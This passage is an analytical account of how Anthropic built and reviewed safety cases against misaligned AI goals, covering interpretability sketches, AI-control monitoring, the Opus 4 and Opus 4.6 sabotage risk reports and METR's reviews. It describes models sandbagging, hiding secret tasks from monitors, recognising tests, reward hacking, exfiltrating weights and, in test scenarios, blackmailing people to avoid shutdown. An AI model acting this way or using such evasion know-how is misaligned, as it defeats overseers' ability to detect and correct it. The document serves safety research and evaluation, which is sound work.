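1. It extracts features from every layer of the model. It lists human concepts connected with sabotage, such as deception and secret agendas, and uses a weaker AI model, along with experiments, to find the matching features.
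2. Researchers sort these features by hand. Deception is of moderate concern, because it often appears harmlessly. An intention to carry out a harmful plan is of high concern.
3. The developer watches the features while the model is in use. A high-concern feature ends the session, and if such features appear more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker one.
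4. To catch a model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, researchers tell it that it is in unmonitored use, and amplify a feature linked to treating statements as true. They then compare its behaviour with a run in which they have convinced it that it is in a test.
5. The developer never trains the model on any of these features, so training gives the model no reason to suppress them.

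The developer then has to show that the method works. Researchers build three "model organisms", models deliberately made to misbehave, and check that high-concern features appear when, and only when, one of them acts against its instructions. They also switch the features off. If the bad behaviour stops, the features help to cause it and are not just correlated with it. Finally, one team tries to build a misaligned model that can escape detection, and another team tries to catch it. The first team knows the procedure but not the particular features, and has to explain how training could plausibly produce its model.

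One step addresses the worry that the autoencoder might miss a feature. Researchers estimate how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden behaviour and how many the autoencoder needs to learn the corresponding feature. If, for illustration, planting takes 1,000 examples and learning takes 100, the developer should run the autoencoder on at least a tenth of the training data, so that it processes about 100 of the planted examples. If learning took more examples than planting, one pass through all the data would not be enough. The sketch assumes that a deliberately planted behaviour needs fewer examples than a naturally occurring one, so a method that catches the first should catch the second.

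Every result in the sketch is imaginary, and Grosse assumed that the experiments would go well. He listed many ways in which they might not:

- A feature for harmful intentions might activate when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, as well as when it has a plan of its own.
- Features might change their meaning during a long piece of reasoning.
- A model whose internal activity researchers have altered might notice that something is odd.
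- Real misalignment might arise differently from the kinds that researchers know how to build.
- It is unclear what counts as winning the contest between the two teams. If the attackers win once and the defenders then improve their method and win every later round, the defenders may only have learned to catch the attackers' favourite tricks.

The last problem is serious because the whole argument rests on that contest. The sketch shows how an interpretability case could avoid claiming a complete understanding of the model, but only by becoming partly a behavioural argument again, since the evidence that the features can be trusted comes from tests on other models.

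In principle, the two other sketches do not need interpretability. The one on AI control follows an approach that a Redwood Research researcher had urged in 2023, in which the developer prepares for a model that may be malign. A weaker, trusted model reads the strong model's outputs and flags suspicious ones, and the developer tests this monitoring by training the strong model to evade it. This is close to the worked example of a closely monitored model. Grosse admitted that it is very hard to give rigorous guarantees from observed outputs alone. He also noted that the control argument fails if someone steals the model, because the monitoring would not go with it.

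In the third sketch, the developer examines whether training rewards deception. Researchers give a model a scratchpad hidden from the training process and adjust the model so that it initially reasons deceptively 10% to 90% of the time. They check whether deceptive answers score higher than honest ones and whether deception becomes more common during training. If deception steadily declines, training probably does not encourage it. This sketch covers only one stage of training and depends on the scratchpad reflecting the model's real reasoning, so Grosse presented it as one part of a larger case.

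Grosse expected a real case to mix all three approaches. The list of evidence in version 2.1 fits this, because the interpretability and incentives sketches produce evidence on alignment and the control sketch describes mitigations. The post also suggests what a useful standard might have contained, such as having an opposing team try to defeat the method and a rule against training on the evidence. The policy includes neither for the case about goals. But Anthropic was still inexperienced. It later called such cases "uncharted territory for the field" and said that it had published sketches but had never prepared a complete case.

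### Why a policy might name no method

In May 2025 Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on mechanistic interpretability, argued against relying on his field. Nanda (2025) wrote in a personal capacity, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, "with interpretability or otherwise".

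Nanda's reasons included that interpretability methods make errors and that researchers have no ground truth for checking an explanation, since nobody knows independently what a network is doing. Proving that a model is not deceptive is even harder. Most of the limitations in Grosse's sketch are particular cases of these problems.

Nanda thought a sufficiently intelligent system could get around behavioural tests too, so he wanted several imperfect defences, including interpretability. He objected to treating interpretability as "the one true path" to detecting deception. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* he traced that view partly to people demanding more rigour from behavioural methods than from interpretability.

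Nanda's argument supports Anthropic's decision not to make interpretability a condition on its own, but it gives less support to the clause Anthropic wrote. He asked for a combination of defences. Under version 2.1, Anthropic decides which evidence is relevant, so it can comply by offering several kinds or only one. A clause closer to his view would have required independent kinds of evidence without saying which.

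His pessimism is also about superintelligent systems, whereas AI R&D-4 concerns a model about as capable as a junior employee. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, he was more hopeful about the early stages, and thought that developers who get those right can be "pretty confident" that a system is not sabotaging them. He had also become enthusiastic about probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise a concept in a model's internal activity. A probe can be useful without explaining how the model works, so a policy that required a mechanistic explanation might have ruled out one of the more practical tools. Grosse had also noted that supervised probes could be used instead of mechanistic interpretability in a broadly similar case.

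In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Nanda explained that his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely and now preferred work that it could check on current models and connect to concrete safety goals. If version 2.0 had required a full mechanistic account of the model, Anthropic would have tied its policy to a goal that a leading team abandoned about fourteen months later.

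### Why Amodei still wanted it

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, within weeks of version 2.1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a future "brain scan" that would be likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He thought such scans would probably be "a key part" of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models, such as those at ASL-4.

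This is hard to reconcile with the policy then in force, which did not firmly require a case about goals at either threshold tied to ASL-4 safeguards. The essay shows that the person who would judge such a case expected interpretability to be important in it, but it does not bind him or his successors.

Amodei's main reason was that behavioural tests are weak at detecting deception. He compared them to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is not dependable. He also thought that interpretability might produce convincing evidence of danger, and that the debate about power-seeking AI was so polarised partly because nobody had caught a model "red-handed".

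Amodei gave a more technical reason in a footnote. He wanted interpretability to serve as the test data for alignment. Machine-learning researchers judge a model on data kept out of its training, because a model can do well on its training data for the wrong reasons. Training methods push a model to appear aligned, and a separate look inside could show whether it is. He warned against training a model directly on interpretability results and against consulting them too often during one training run, because each correction based on them leaks some information about the test into the training. Grosse's hypothetical developer follows the first of these rules.

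The warning complicates any proposal to make an interpretability scan a condition of release. A company that cannot release a model until it passes the scan has a strong incentive to adjust the model and scan it again. After enough rounds, the model might pass the scan and still have the problem. Such a requirement would need a limit on repeated attempts, or a second method that the developers had not used.

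The science was also far from ready. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the model's concepts. Its goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei would bet strongly only on reaching that goal within five to ten years, but he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. If Anthropic had made interpretability a condition for using such systems, it might have had to wait for years or rewrite the condition.

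Amodei opposed a legal requirement for the same reason: it was not yet clear what a law should require. He proposed that governments instead make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Anthropic could have put that disclosure rule into its own clause on misaligned goals. In each affirmative case, it would then have had to report what researchers had found inside the model, how much of it they had examined and what they had been unable to check, or that they had not looked. Such a rule would not have needed a mature science or a pass mark. For the model in the worked example, the company could have complied by stating that it had no interpretability evidence.

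## How the case was made for real models

The clause on misaligned goals required Anthropic to write a case only for a model at AI R&D-4, the entry-level researcher threshold. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to be below that threshold, but it wrote a case for each anyway. It wrote the Opus 4 case as practice, and the Opus 4.6 case because it no longer wanted its compliance to depend on its own estimate of how close a model was to the threshold.

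### Judging models against AI R&D-4

Claude Opus 4 was fairly easy to judge. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) explained that the model often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, even in small software projects, where the company had tried hardest to bring out the model's abilities. The model sometimes got two-digit sums wrong and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. Anthropic gave METR further documents behind the judgement, with a commentary by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team, but did not publish them.

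Anthropic called AI R&D-4 its "ASL-4 AI R&D capability threshold" in the pilot. The label is confusing because the policy did not require an ASL-4 standard at that threshold.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to judge. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model reproduces the reasoning. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer show that it fell short. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that three months of better tooling could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. They thought it still struggled to manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities and to weigh the organisation's priorities. But they estimated that it raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

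A survey of 16 people is weak evidence for such an important judgement. Even if they were a random sample of staff and one in six employees disagreed, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 16 did.

In one of the remaining tests, however, Opus 4.6 passed the mark. Anthropic asks models to speed up a piece of low-level code, and treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with a new scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. With the standard setup it reached less than half that, which is below the mark. Anthropic took this as a sign that current tools, and not only the model, were limiting the results. It concluded that Opus 4.6 did not meet the threshold but was in a "gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult", and it expected with high probability that models in the near future could cross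 the threshold.

This conclusion fits awkwardly with the policy's rule that doubt counts against a model, since Anthropic itself called the margin "unclear". The practical difference was small and mainly one of timing, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 protections and also wrote the case. If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed, the policy would have required the case before deployment. The system card, the document Anthropic publishes about a model at its release, was out by 6 February, and the case followed on 10 February.

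Anthropic had promised the case in the system card for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. It said it would write a sabotage risk report for "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" to comply with the policy. This improved on the policy's own trigger, because comparing a new model with a named older one is much easier than deciding whether it could replace a junior colleague. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first described the promise as covering "all future models", and Anthropic restored the word "frontier" four days after its first round of corrections. With that word included, a mid-sized model that surpassed Opus 4.5 might not clearly need a report if a stronger Claude already existed.

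The outside commentator thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, but that its process for deciding "is breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

### The argument of the pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the exercise as practice for requirements the policy might later impose. Holden Karnofsky was one of the report's four authors, and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review with one other person. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to a summary of Samuel Bowman's talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025).

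The pilot concerns "sabotage risk", the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic left out harm that people intend and lesser faults such as flattering users. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low, but not completely negligible". To support this, it first defended three general claims about the model, then used them to argue that each of nine routes to catastrophe was unlikely.

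Anthropic first argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, relying mostly on the evidence it had used to rule out AI R&D-4. A model could pretend to be incompetent, which researchers call sandbagging, but Anthropic gave three reasons for doubting that Opus 4 was doing this. It had trained the model hard to be reliable, which would make pretending difficult. A model that seemed unreliable would also get less work and less access, which would be unlikely to help it carry out a plan. Finally, Opus 4's performance fitted a gradual trend across models, so if it was sandbagging, models must have gone quickly from real incompetence to skilled pretence.

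Anthropic next claims that on complex tasks Opus 4 cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to. It ran three tests of this:

- In SHADE-Arena, a model gets an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, and has to finish the secret one without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it could not stop itself from mentioning the secret task.
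- In a test of research sandbagging, the model had to do machine-learning work badly on purpose under the eye of a weaker model. Its attempts were mostly either obvious or not really bad.
- In a test of strategy, the model had to choose how often to misbehave when a monitor checked only some of its work. It did extremely poorly in the conditions closest to real use, and somewhat better when it could easily foresee which work the monitor would check.

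Anthropic warned that it was not highly confident it had brought out the model's full ability on any of the three, and that better prompting might raise the results noticeably.

Anthropic's remaining claim, the closest to the concern of 2023, is that Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations, although it may still do clearly misaligned things in rare, isolated situations. The main evidence is an alignment audit, a broad search before release for hidden goals, deception and similar faults. The audit used well over a dozen behavioural tests and hundreds of hours of human interaction with the model and its earlier versions. In extreme invented scenarios, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people who appeared to be about to shut it down, but it nearly always described openly what it was doing. Anthropic saw no sign of an ongoing plan in ordinary use.

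As evidence that the audit could find hidden faults, Anthropic cited two exercises in which its auditors had caught model organisms like those in Roger Grosse's sketches. It also considered whether Opus 4 might behave well only because it recognised the tests. The model showed clear signs of recognising a test in about 5% of the conversations that an automated auditor had produced, and its behaviour changed little in those cases.

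The nine pathways include deliberately poor work on safety research, tampering with the training data of later models, copying the model's own weights out of the company, and influencing government decisions. Anthropic rated each by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. A pathway that needs many separate acts is unlikely if the model has no lasting goal, and one that needs skilled, secret work is unlikely if the model is unreliable and bad at hiding. The general claims help least where a few simple acts would be enough, so Anthropic considered leaks of company information the least well-mitigated pathway and the most likely source of a significant incident. But it thought a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other pathways.

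Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, and "reasonably confident" in the assessment as a whole. It stated its confidence in words because its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a probability. It based its conclusion on the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the monitoring and security around it. Substantially weakening any of these could substantially raise the risk.

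Anthropic also listed the circumstances that would put the conclusion in doubt, such as a new model with a gain in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 passed this check, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, mainly because both recognised tests more often. Anthropic had released both models before it finished the report, so when it published its first case about misaligned goals, the case did not cover its newest models.

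### What METR could and could not confirm

METR received an unredacted draft of the pilot report on 20 August 2025 and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on 28 October. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. It agreed with the claim about unreliability and "mostly" agreed with the claims about hiding and about goals.

METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about what a model's written reasoning can show. Anthropic had argued that a model would need to plan in order to hide a motive effectively, that the planning would appear in its reasoning text, and that nobody had seen any there. METR thought this was true of complex tasks but perhaps not of simple ones, such as keeping quiet about its goals or behaving well in tests, which a model might do by something like instinct. METR therefore thought Anthropic had been too quick to rule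 out that evaluation awareness had affected its audit. It still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

During the review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, one of which was that training had not penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning. Such a penalty could teach a model to leave them out, which would weaken an argument that relied on reading its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the reasoning text had been negligible. Only after METR asked for details did Anthropic investigate, find that this might not be true, and revise the report. It attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication and said that it had reduced this kind of pressure in newer models.

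METR also found the model-organism exercises unconvincing. The planted behaviours had been broad, common and easy to trigger, so the auditors' success in finding them told METR little about subtle or rare misalignment. METR had a similar doubt about reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut its developers did not intend. Anthropic had penalised the shortcuts it caught, which might have taught the model to hide them. Anthropic replied that the model's mentions of shortcuts had fallen in step with the shortcuts in its code, whereas the mentions would fall faster if the model were learning to hide them. METR did not find it obvious that they would.

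METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, so that it could check those answers independently, but it had managed only one interview by the time it published its review. It also could not directly confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute separated Opus 4 from its predecessor. Anthropic had the right to review the text before publication, though METR reported that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. The review still led Anthropic to deal with some of the six significant issues listed in an earlier version, which is partly why the published version lists three.

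### The case for Claude Opus 4.6

In the February 2026 report, Anthropic could no longer rely as heavily on the model's incompetence. It described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours. Its argument depended on distinguishing coherent misaligned goals, which a model would pursue and conceal across many situations, from context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous aim only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic argued that it could practically rule out the first. It accepted that rare cases of the second might exist undiscovered, and relied on its safeguards to contain them.

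The table gives the four claims, with the verdicts from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

| Claim | Main evidence | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | Wide use of earlier models without warning signs; narrow training tasks; the difficulty of making such models on purpose | Mostly agree |
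| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of early use, outside testing | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Errors on complex tasks; weak results on sabotage tests; exercises with model organisms | Uncertain |
| Opus 4.6 has limits in unwritten reasoning and long-term planning that make ambitious harm very difficult under the safeguards | Weak results without written reasoning; the staff survey | Agree |

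Some of this evidence was new. To check that training did not reward power-seeking, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 scan every training environment and score it for that risk from 0 to 100. None scored above 18. METR learned privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that Anthropic staff had then given those a basic check. METR also objected that goals might come from other stages of training, which the scan did not examine.

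To check for hidden messages in the model's reasoning, Anthropic replaced the reasoning with a paraphrase while the model solved mathematics problems. The model did no worse, so it was not relying on a code hidden in the wording, at least in mathematics. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.6 could solve half of the problems that take people about three minutes, which suggests that it cannot work out a long plan without writing it down.

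On SHADE-Arena, the model completed the secret task undetected 18% of the time when a monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic inferred that a model with a real hidden goal would be overwhelmingly likely to get caught. That inference needs some care, because a model can also fail the test by not finishing the secret task. Anthropic told METR that the test had methodological problems and that the true figure was probably lower. This slightly reassured METR about the model but made it slightly worried about the other experiments.

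METR's "uncertain" matters more than its place in the table suggests, because if Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, METR's agreement that the assessment found no dangerous ones would mean much less. METR doubted that the model was unable to hide them because Anthropic had used many artificial scenarios without studying in depth how the model's behaviour changed when it recognised them. METR had also seen misaligned behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, that was hard to reconcile with the idea that training had instilled honesty. It added that Anthropic had never said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would count as evidence of a dangerous goal.

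METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had shown very little about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR did not think a small staff survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities, and it wanted falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

Yet METR agreed with the overall conclusion, "very low but not negligible". In its summary of the review, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer in March could reasonably use this evidence, but it was not available to anyone deciding in early February whether to release the model, which is the decision a safety case is supposed to inform.

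### From "very low" to "low"

Version 3.0 of the policy turned assessments of this kind into regular Risk Reports, and in May METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research. Anthropic also gives each new model a short "alignment risk" rating in its system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rated the risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reported no new concerning alignment properties compared with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had also rated very low. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the full rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6.

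The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, rates the risk "low". Two earlier ratings had stayed at "very low" while conceding that the risk had risen within that range. Anthropic had used "very low" for Opus 4, which failed at tasks of under an hour, and for Opus 5 a year later, so the phrase had covered a wide range of models. Because the pilot team could not agree on a probability, nobody can say how large the step from "very low" to "low" is. It is also unclear from the rating alone whether the risk rose gradually past a boundary or something particular to Opus 5.5 raised it.

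These ratings cover released models, but Anthropic expects a substantial part of the risk to come from use inside the company, where a model has the most access. According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 Risk Report covers an internal-only model that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". He also noted a big jump from Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

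### What interpretability contributed

Anthropic used interpretability in a different way in each of the two full cases, and the table separates the individual uses.

| Document | Use of interpretability | Weight in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, alignment audit | None "in any significant way" | Absent |
| Pilot, tampering with later models' training data | Expected progress in tracing a model's behaviour to its training data and in comparing models internally | A weak factor, alongside a strong and a moderate one |
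| Opus 4.6, expectations from earlier models | A limited inspection of models such as Opus 4.5 | Additional reassurance |
| Opus 4.6, search for hidden goals | Several person-weeks of open-ended investigation | Supports the behavioural tests |
| Opus 4.6, realism of the tests | Suppressing the internal features that might lead the model to believe it was in a test | Supports the behavioural tests |

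The pilot therefore shows that Anthropic could build an affirmative case about misaligned goals without interpretability, at least for a model that was bad at hiding things. Anthropic did not see this as a lasting solution. It wrote that it expected internal methods to give "firmer assurances" against models that deliberately undermine their tests, and that this behavior would become harder to rule out as models improved.

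In February 2026, interpretability researchers spent several weeks of combined effort looking inside Opus 4.6, by hand and with semi-automated tools. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that they would have found a coherent misaligned goal if one had been active in many contexts. They would probably have missed one that was active only in situations they did not study. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on what the model writes, but it is modest. It is weakest for context-dependent misalignment, which Anthropic could not exclude by other means.

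Suppressing test recognition may have been the more valuable contribution. Anthropic ran most of its important tests with and without steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal activity that strengthen or weaken a particular concept. If the model still behaved well when steered to be less suspicious of a test, its good behaviour is more likely to be genuine. Purely behavioural methods can make a test more realistic but cannot directly reduce the model's suspicion. The technique still depends on researchers having found the right features. After reading the report, METR continued to name evaluation awareness as a main weakness and recommended investigating it more deeply.

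The conclusion about Opus 4.6 does not depend on any of this interpretability work. The clearest evidence is in Anthropic's rules for extending the report to later models. Anthropic thought a lighter audit might be enough for models made by further training the same base model with similar methods. That audit would consist of automated behavioural auditing, a review of the training data and SHADE-Arena, with no interpretability work. Without the evidence from the model's internals, Anthropic could still have pointed to the model's errors, its resemblance to Opus 4.5, the behavioural audit and the monitoring, but it would have had a weaker answer to the worry that the model could recognise tests.

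Both cases fall well short of the mechanistic demonstration that Anthropic imagined in its September 2023 announcement. In 2026 the company wrote that it did not yet understand its models' internal states well enough "to make a definitive assessment on the basis of studying the model in isolation", and compared its position to that of neuroscientists, who cannot yet rule out deception in people.

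The case for Opus 4.6 is closer to the sketch in the 2023 policy because it draws on all three of the sciences named there. Anthropic had trained the model towards a particular character, tested its behaviour and examined its internals, and it treated the results as converging evidence. But the sketch described a case about what models "will not" do, while in February 2026 Anthropic claimed only that the chance of a coherent dangerous goal was very low. It relied on monitors and security controls for narrower kinds of misalignment. The sketch also called for enough progress in interpretability to support the case, but Anthropic made this one with methods that it said could not yet fully describe a model's goals and reasoning.

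## How interpretability returned in the 2026 rewrite

Two weeks after it published the case for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, lists mechanistic interpretability among the company's plans. No version since 2023 had mentioned the field. The rewrite also dropped Anthropic's commitment to write an affirmative case about misaligned goals, an argument that interpretability might have supported.

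### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but nobody gains by acting alone. The overall danger from AI depends on all the leading developers. Anthropic argued that if one of them stopped to build safeguards while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

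In the announcement, Anthropic also described practical difficulties. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it had supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had described its highest standard for protecting model weights, SL5, as "currently not possible".

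Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Critics had foreseen that temptation in 2023, and Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting it.

These reasons explain the changes to security better than the changes to evidence about goals. A company probably cannot keep out a determined intelligence service without a government's help, but it can examine its own model alone, as Anthropic had just done with Opus 4.6. The argument against waiting does apply to evidence about goals, because a company that waited would fall behind if a satisfactory case took a year longer to make than a rival took to build an equally capable model. That is a reason not to promise to stop until the case is ready, but a weak reason to withdraw the promise to write one.

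### Two columns

Version 3.0 has a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry would need to do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic technical training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
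| Help for expert-backed teams in making weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against theft by states |
| Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage by a model | Describe the models' abilities and inclinations, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
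| Automation of the work of large, top-tier research teams | Security research, comprehensive logs, alignment assessments, red-teaming and Risk Reports | A strong argument covering users, insiders and the models' own goals |

Anthropic calls the industry column its "north star" but says that it cannot commit to following it unilaterally.

Interpretability appears in the last row, in the company's column, where Anthropic says it will perform "systematic alignment assessments" of Claude's behaviour and inclinations, "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability and adversarial red-teaming to test our auditing methods".

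In the industry column of the same row, Anthropic says a developer should make a "strong argument" that training has not given its models dangerous goals, whether on purpose or by accident, or that for some other reason the models will probably not cause a catastrophe on their own. It expects the argument to need some combination of internal restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive. Anthropic does not specify what kind of research should supply this evidence, so a developer with excellent monitoring and persuasive behavioural tests could meet the recommendation without any interpretability.

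Anthropic does warn that, by that stage, AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so analysts should consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. Looking inside a model could help them check, but if the model also wrote the interpretability tools or summarised their results, it could have manipulated those too.

The clause is in the row for automated research, the most advanced threshold in the table. For sabotage, where the question of a model's goals is most direct, Anthropic promises only a description in its own plan.

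### What "meaningfully" leaves open

Anthropic did not say how much interpretability work would count as meaningful. It could spend a few days looking for features linked to deception, or several months tracing how the model chooses its actions, and call either meaningful. It also did not say what would happen if the evidence from inside the model conflicted with the behavioural tests, or whether the work had to be finished before release.

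It is also unclear whether "to test our auditing methods" applies only to the red-teaming or to interpretability as well. Interpretability would help assess Claude directly on the first reading, and would help check the other methods on the second.

The company column only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, so any answer would be in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The relevant goal was called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the public document in which Anthropic describes the character and principles it wants Claude to have. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026, with a target date of 1 October, according to the archive in its *Previous goals* (2026).

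Under this goal, Anthropic would make sure that its alignment assessments used both interpretability and other techniques. It would "aim" to use interpretability to give "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". This is the nearest thing to a definition of "meaningfully", and it is reasonable. Interpretability work that only confirmed the results of behavioural tests would not meet it, but suppressing Opus 4.6's recognition of tests, as Anthropic had done in February, probably would. The Roadmap leaves out the word "mechanistic", so a simple probe might count even if it explained nothing about how the model works.

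Anthropic would run the assessment before publicly releasing any model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. For internal models, it allowed itself "a reasonable period of time" after deployment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary use in the meantime. If the main danger comes from models operating inside the company, the stricter deadline should apply to internal models instead.

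Anthropic had "high confidence" that it could achieve the rest of the alignment assessment goal but only "moderate confidence" about interpretability. One difficulty was that it might not finish interpretability work on a new model by the release date.

### How Anthropic graded the goal

Anthropic changed the goal once, on 10 July, to clarify when it would update the public Constitution, and left the interpretability wording the same. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, eighteen days after the target date.

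In its own assessment, Anthropic wrote that interpretability had become "an important part" of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards included interpretability evidence. Anthropic had tested its arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It also tried a systematic check of its training data against the Constitution, but stopped running it routinely because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

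It is easy to check whether a system card includes interpretability, but harder to judge whether it added anything to the behavioural evidence, and Anthropic did not address that part of its goal. It graded another goal much more precisely on the same day. It had promised to develop an internal method for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters that would do at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty. The method beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic had said beforehand what would count as success, so it could call that goal completed. It called the Constitution goal "retired" and never said whether it had met the interpretability part.

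The current Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) updated the same day, contains no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic says it is reflecting on which goals are most effective and will publish more about its thinking. The only specific promise that remains is to keep the public Constitution up to date.

But further down the same page, Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have accomplished most of the goals "listed above" by then, including systematic alignment audits, which it had just taken off the list. Version 3.4 of the policy also still has the interpretability clause, in a column that only summarizes commitments from elsewhere, although the goal it summarized no longer existed after October.

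Anthropic gave a different reason for retiring the goal, so retiring it did not clearly break the promise to "strive to avoid" lowering goals that the company cannot reach. A monitoring goal remains. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This monitoring could support an argument about what a model can get away with, but would provide less evidence about what it wants.

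### Risk Reports and outside reviewers

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which is a firmer requirement than anything in the Roadmap. It is also stricter in some ways than the old affirmative-case clause, which applied only to a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. A Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model, as well as internal models that pose significant additional risks.

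For each threat, including sabotage, Anthropic has to analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether a model has crossed a threshold, and discuss whether it meets the industry recommendation. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the risk and report any Roadmap goals it has missed.

The new requirement is less strict about what the report must conclude. The old clause called for an explanation of how Anthropic had brought the risks to acceptable levels. A Risk Report could instead acknowledge that the risk is high and argue that Anthropic should go ahead anyway, partly because other developers pose similar risks. If that comparison plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

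Anthropic lists capability and alignment evaluations among the required evidence, and other evidence "as appropriate", but does not list interpretability. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. It based this on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained misaligned models, an analysis of the training process, and the alignment assessment. If such misalignment were present, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the misalignment being absent, which is closer to the 2023 question of what a model "will not" do than the 2025 wording was. Better interpretability evidence would strengthen that part of the argument.

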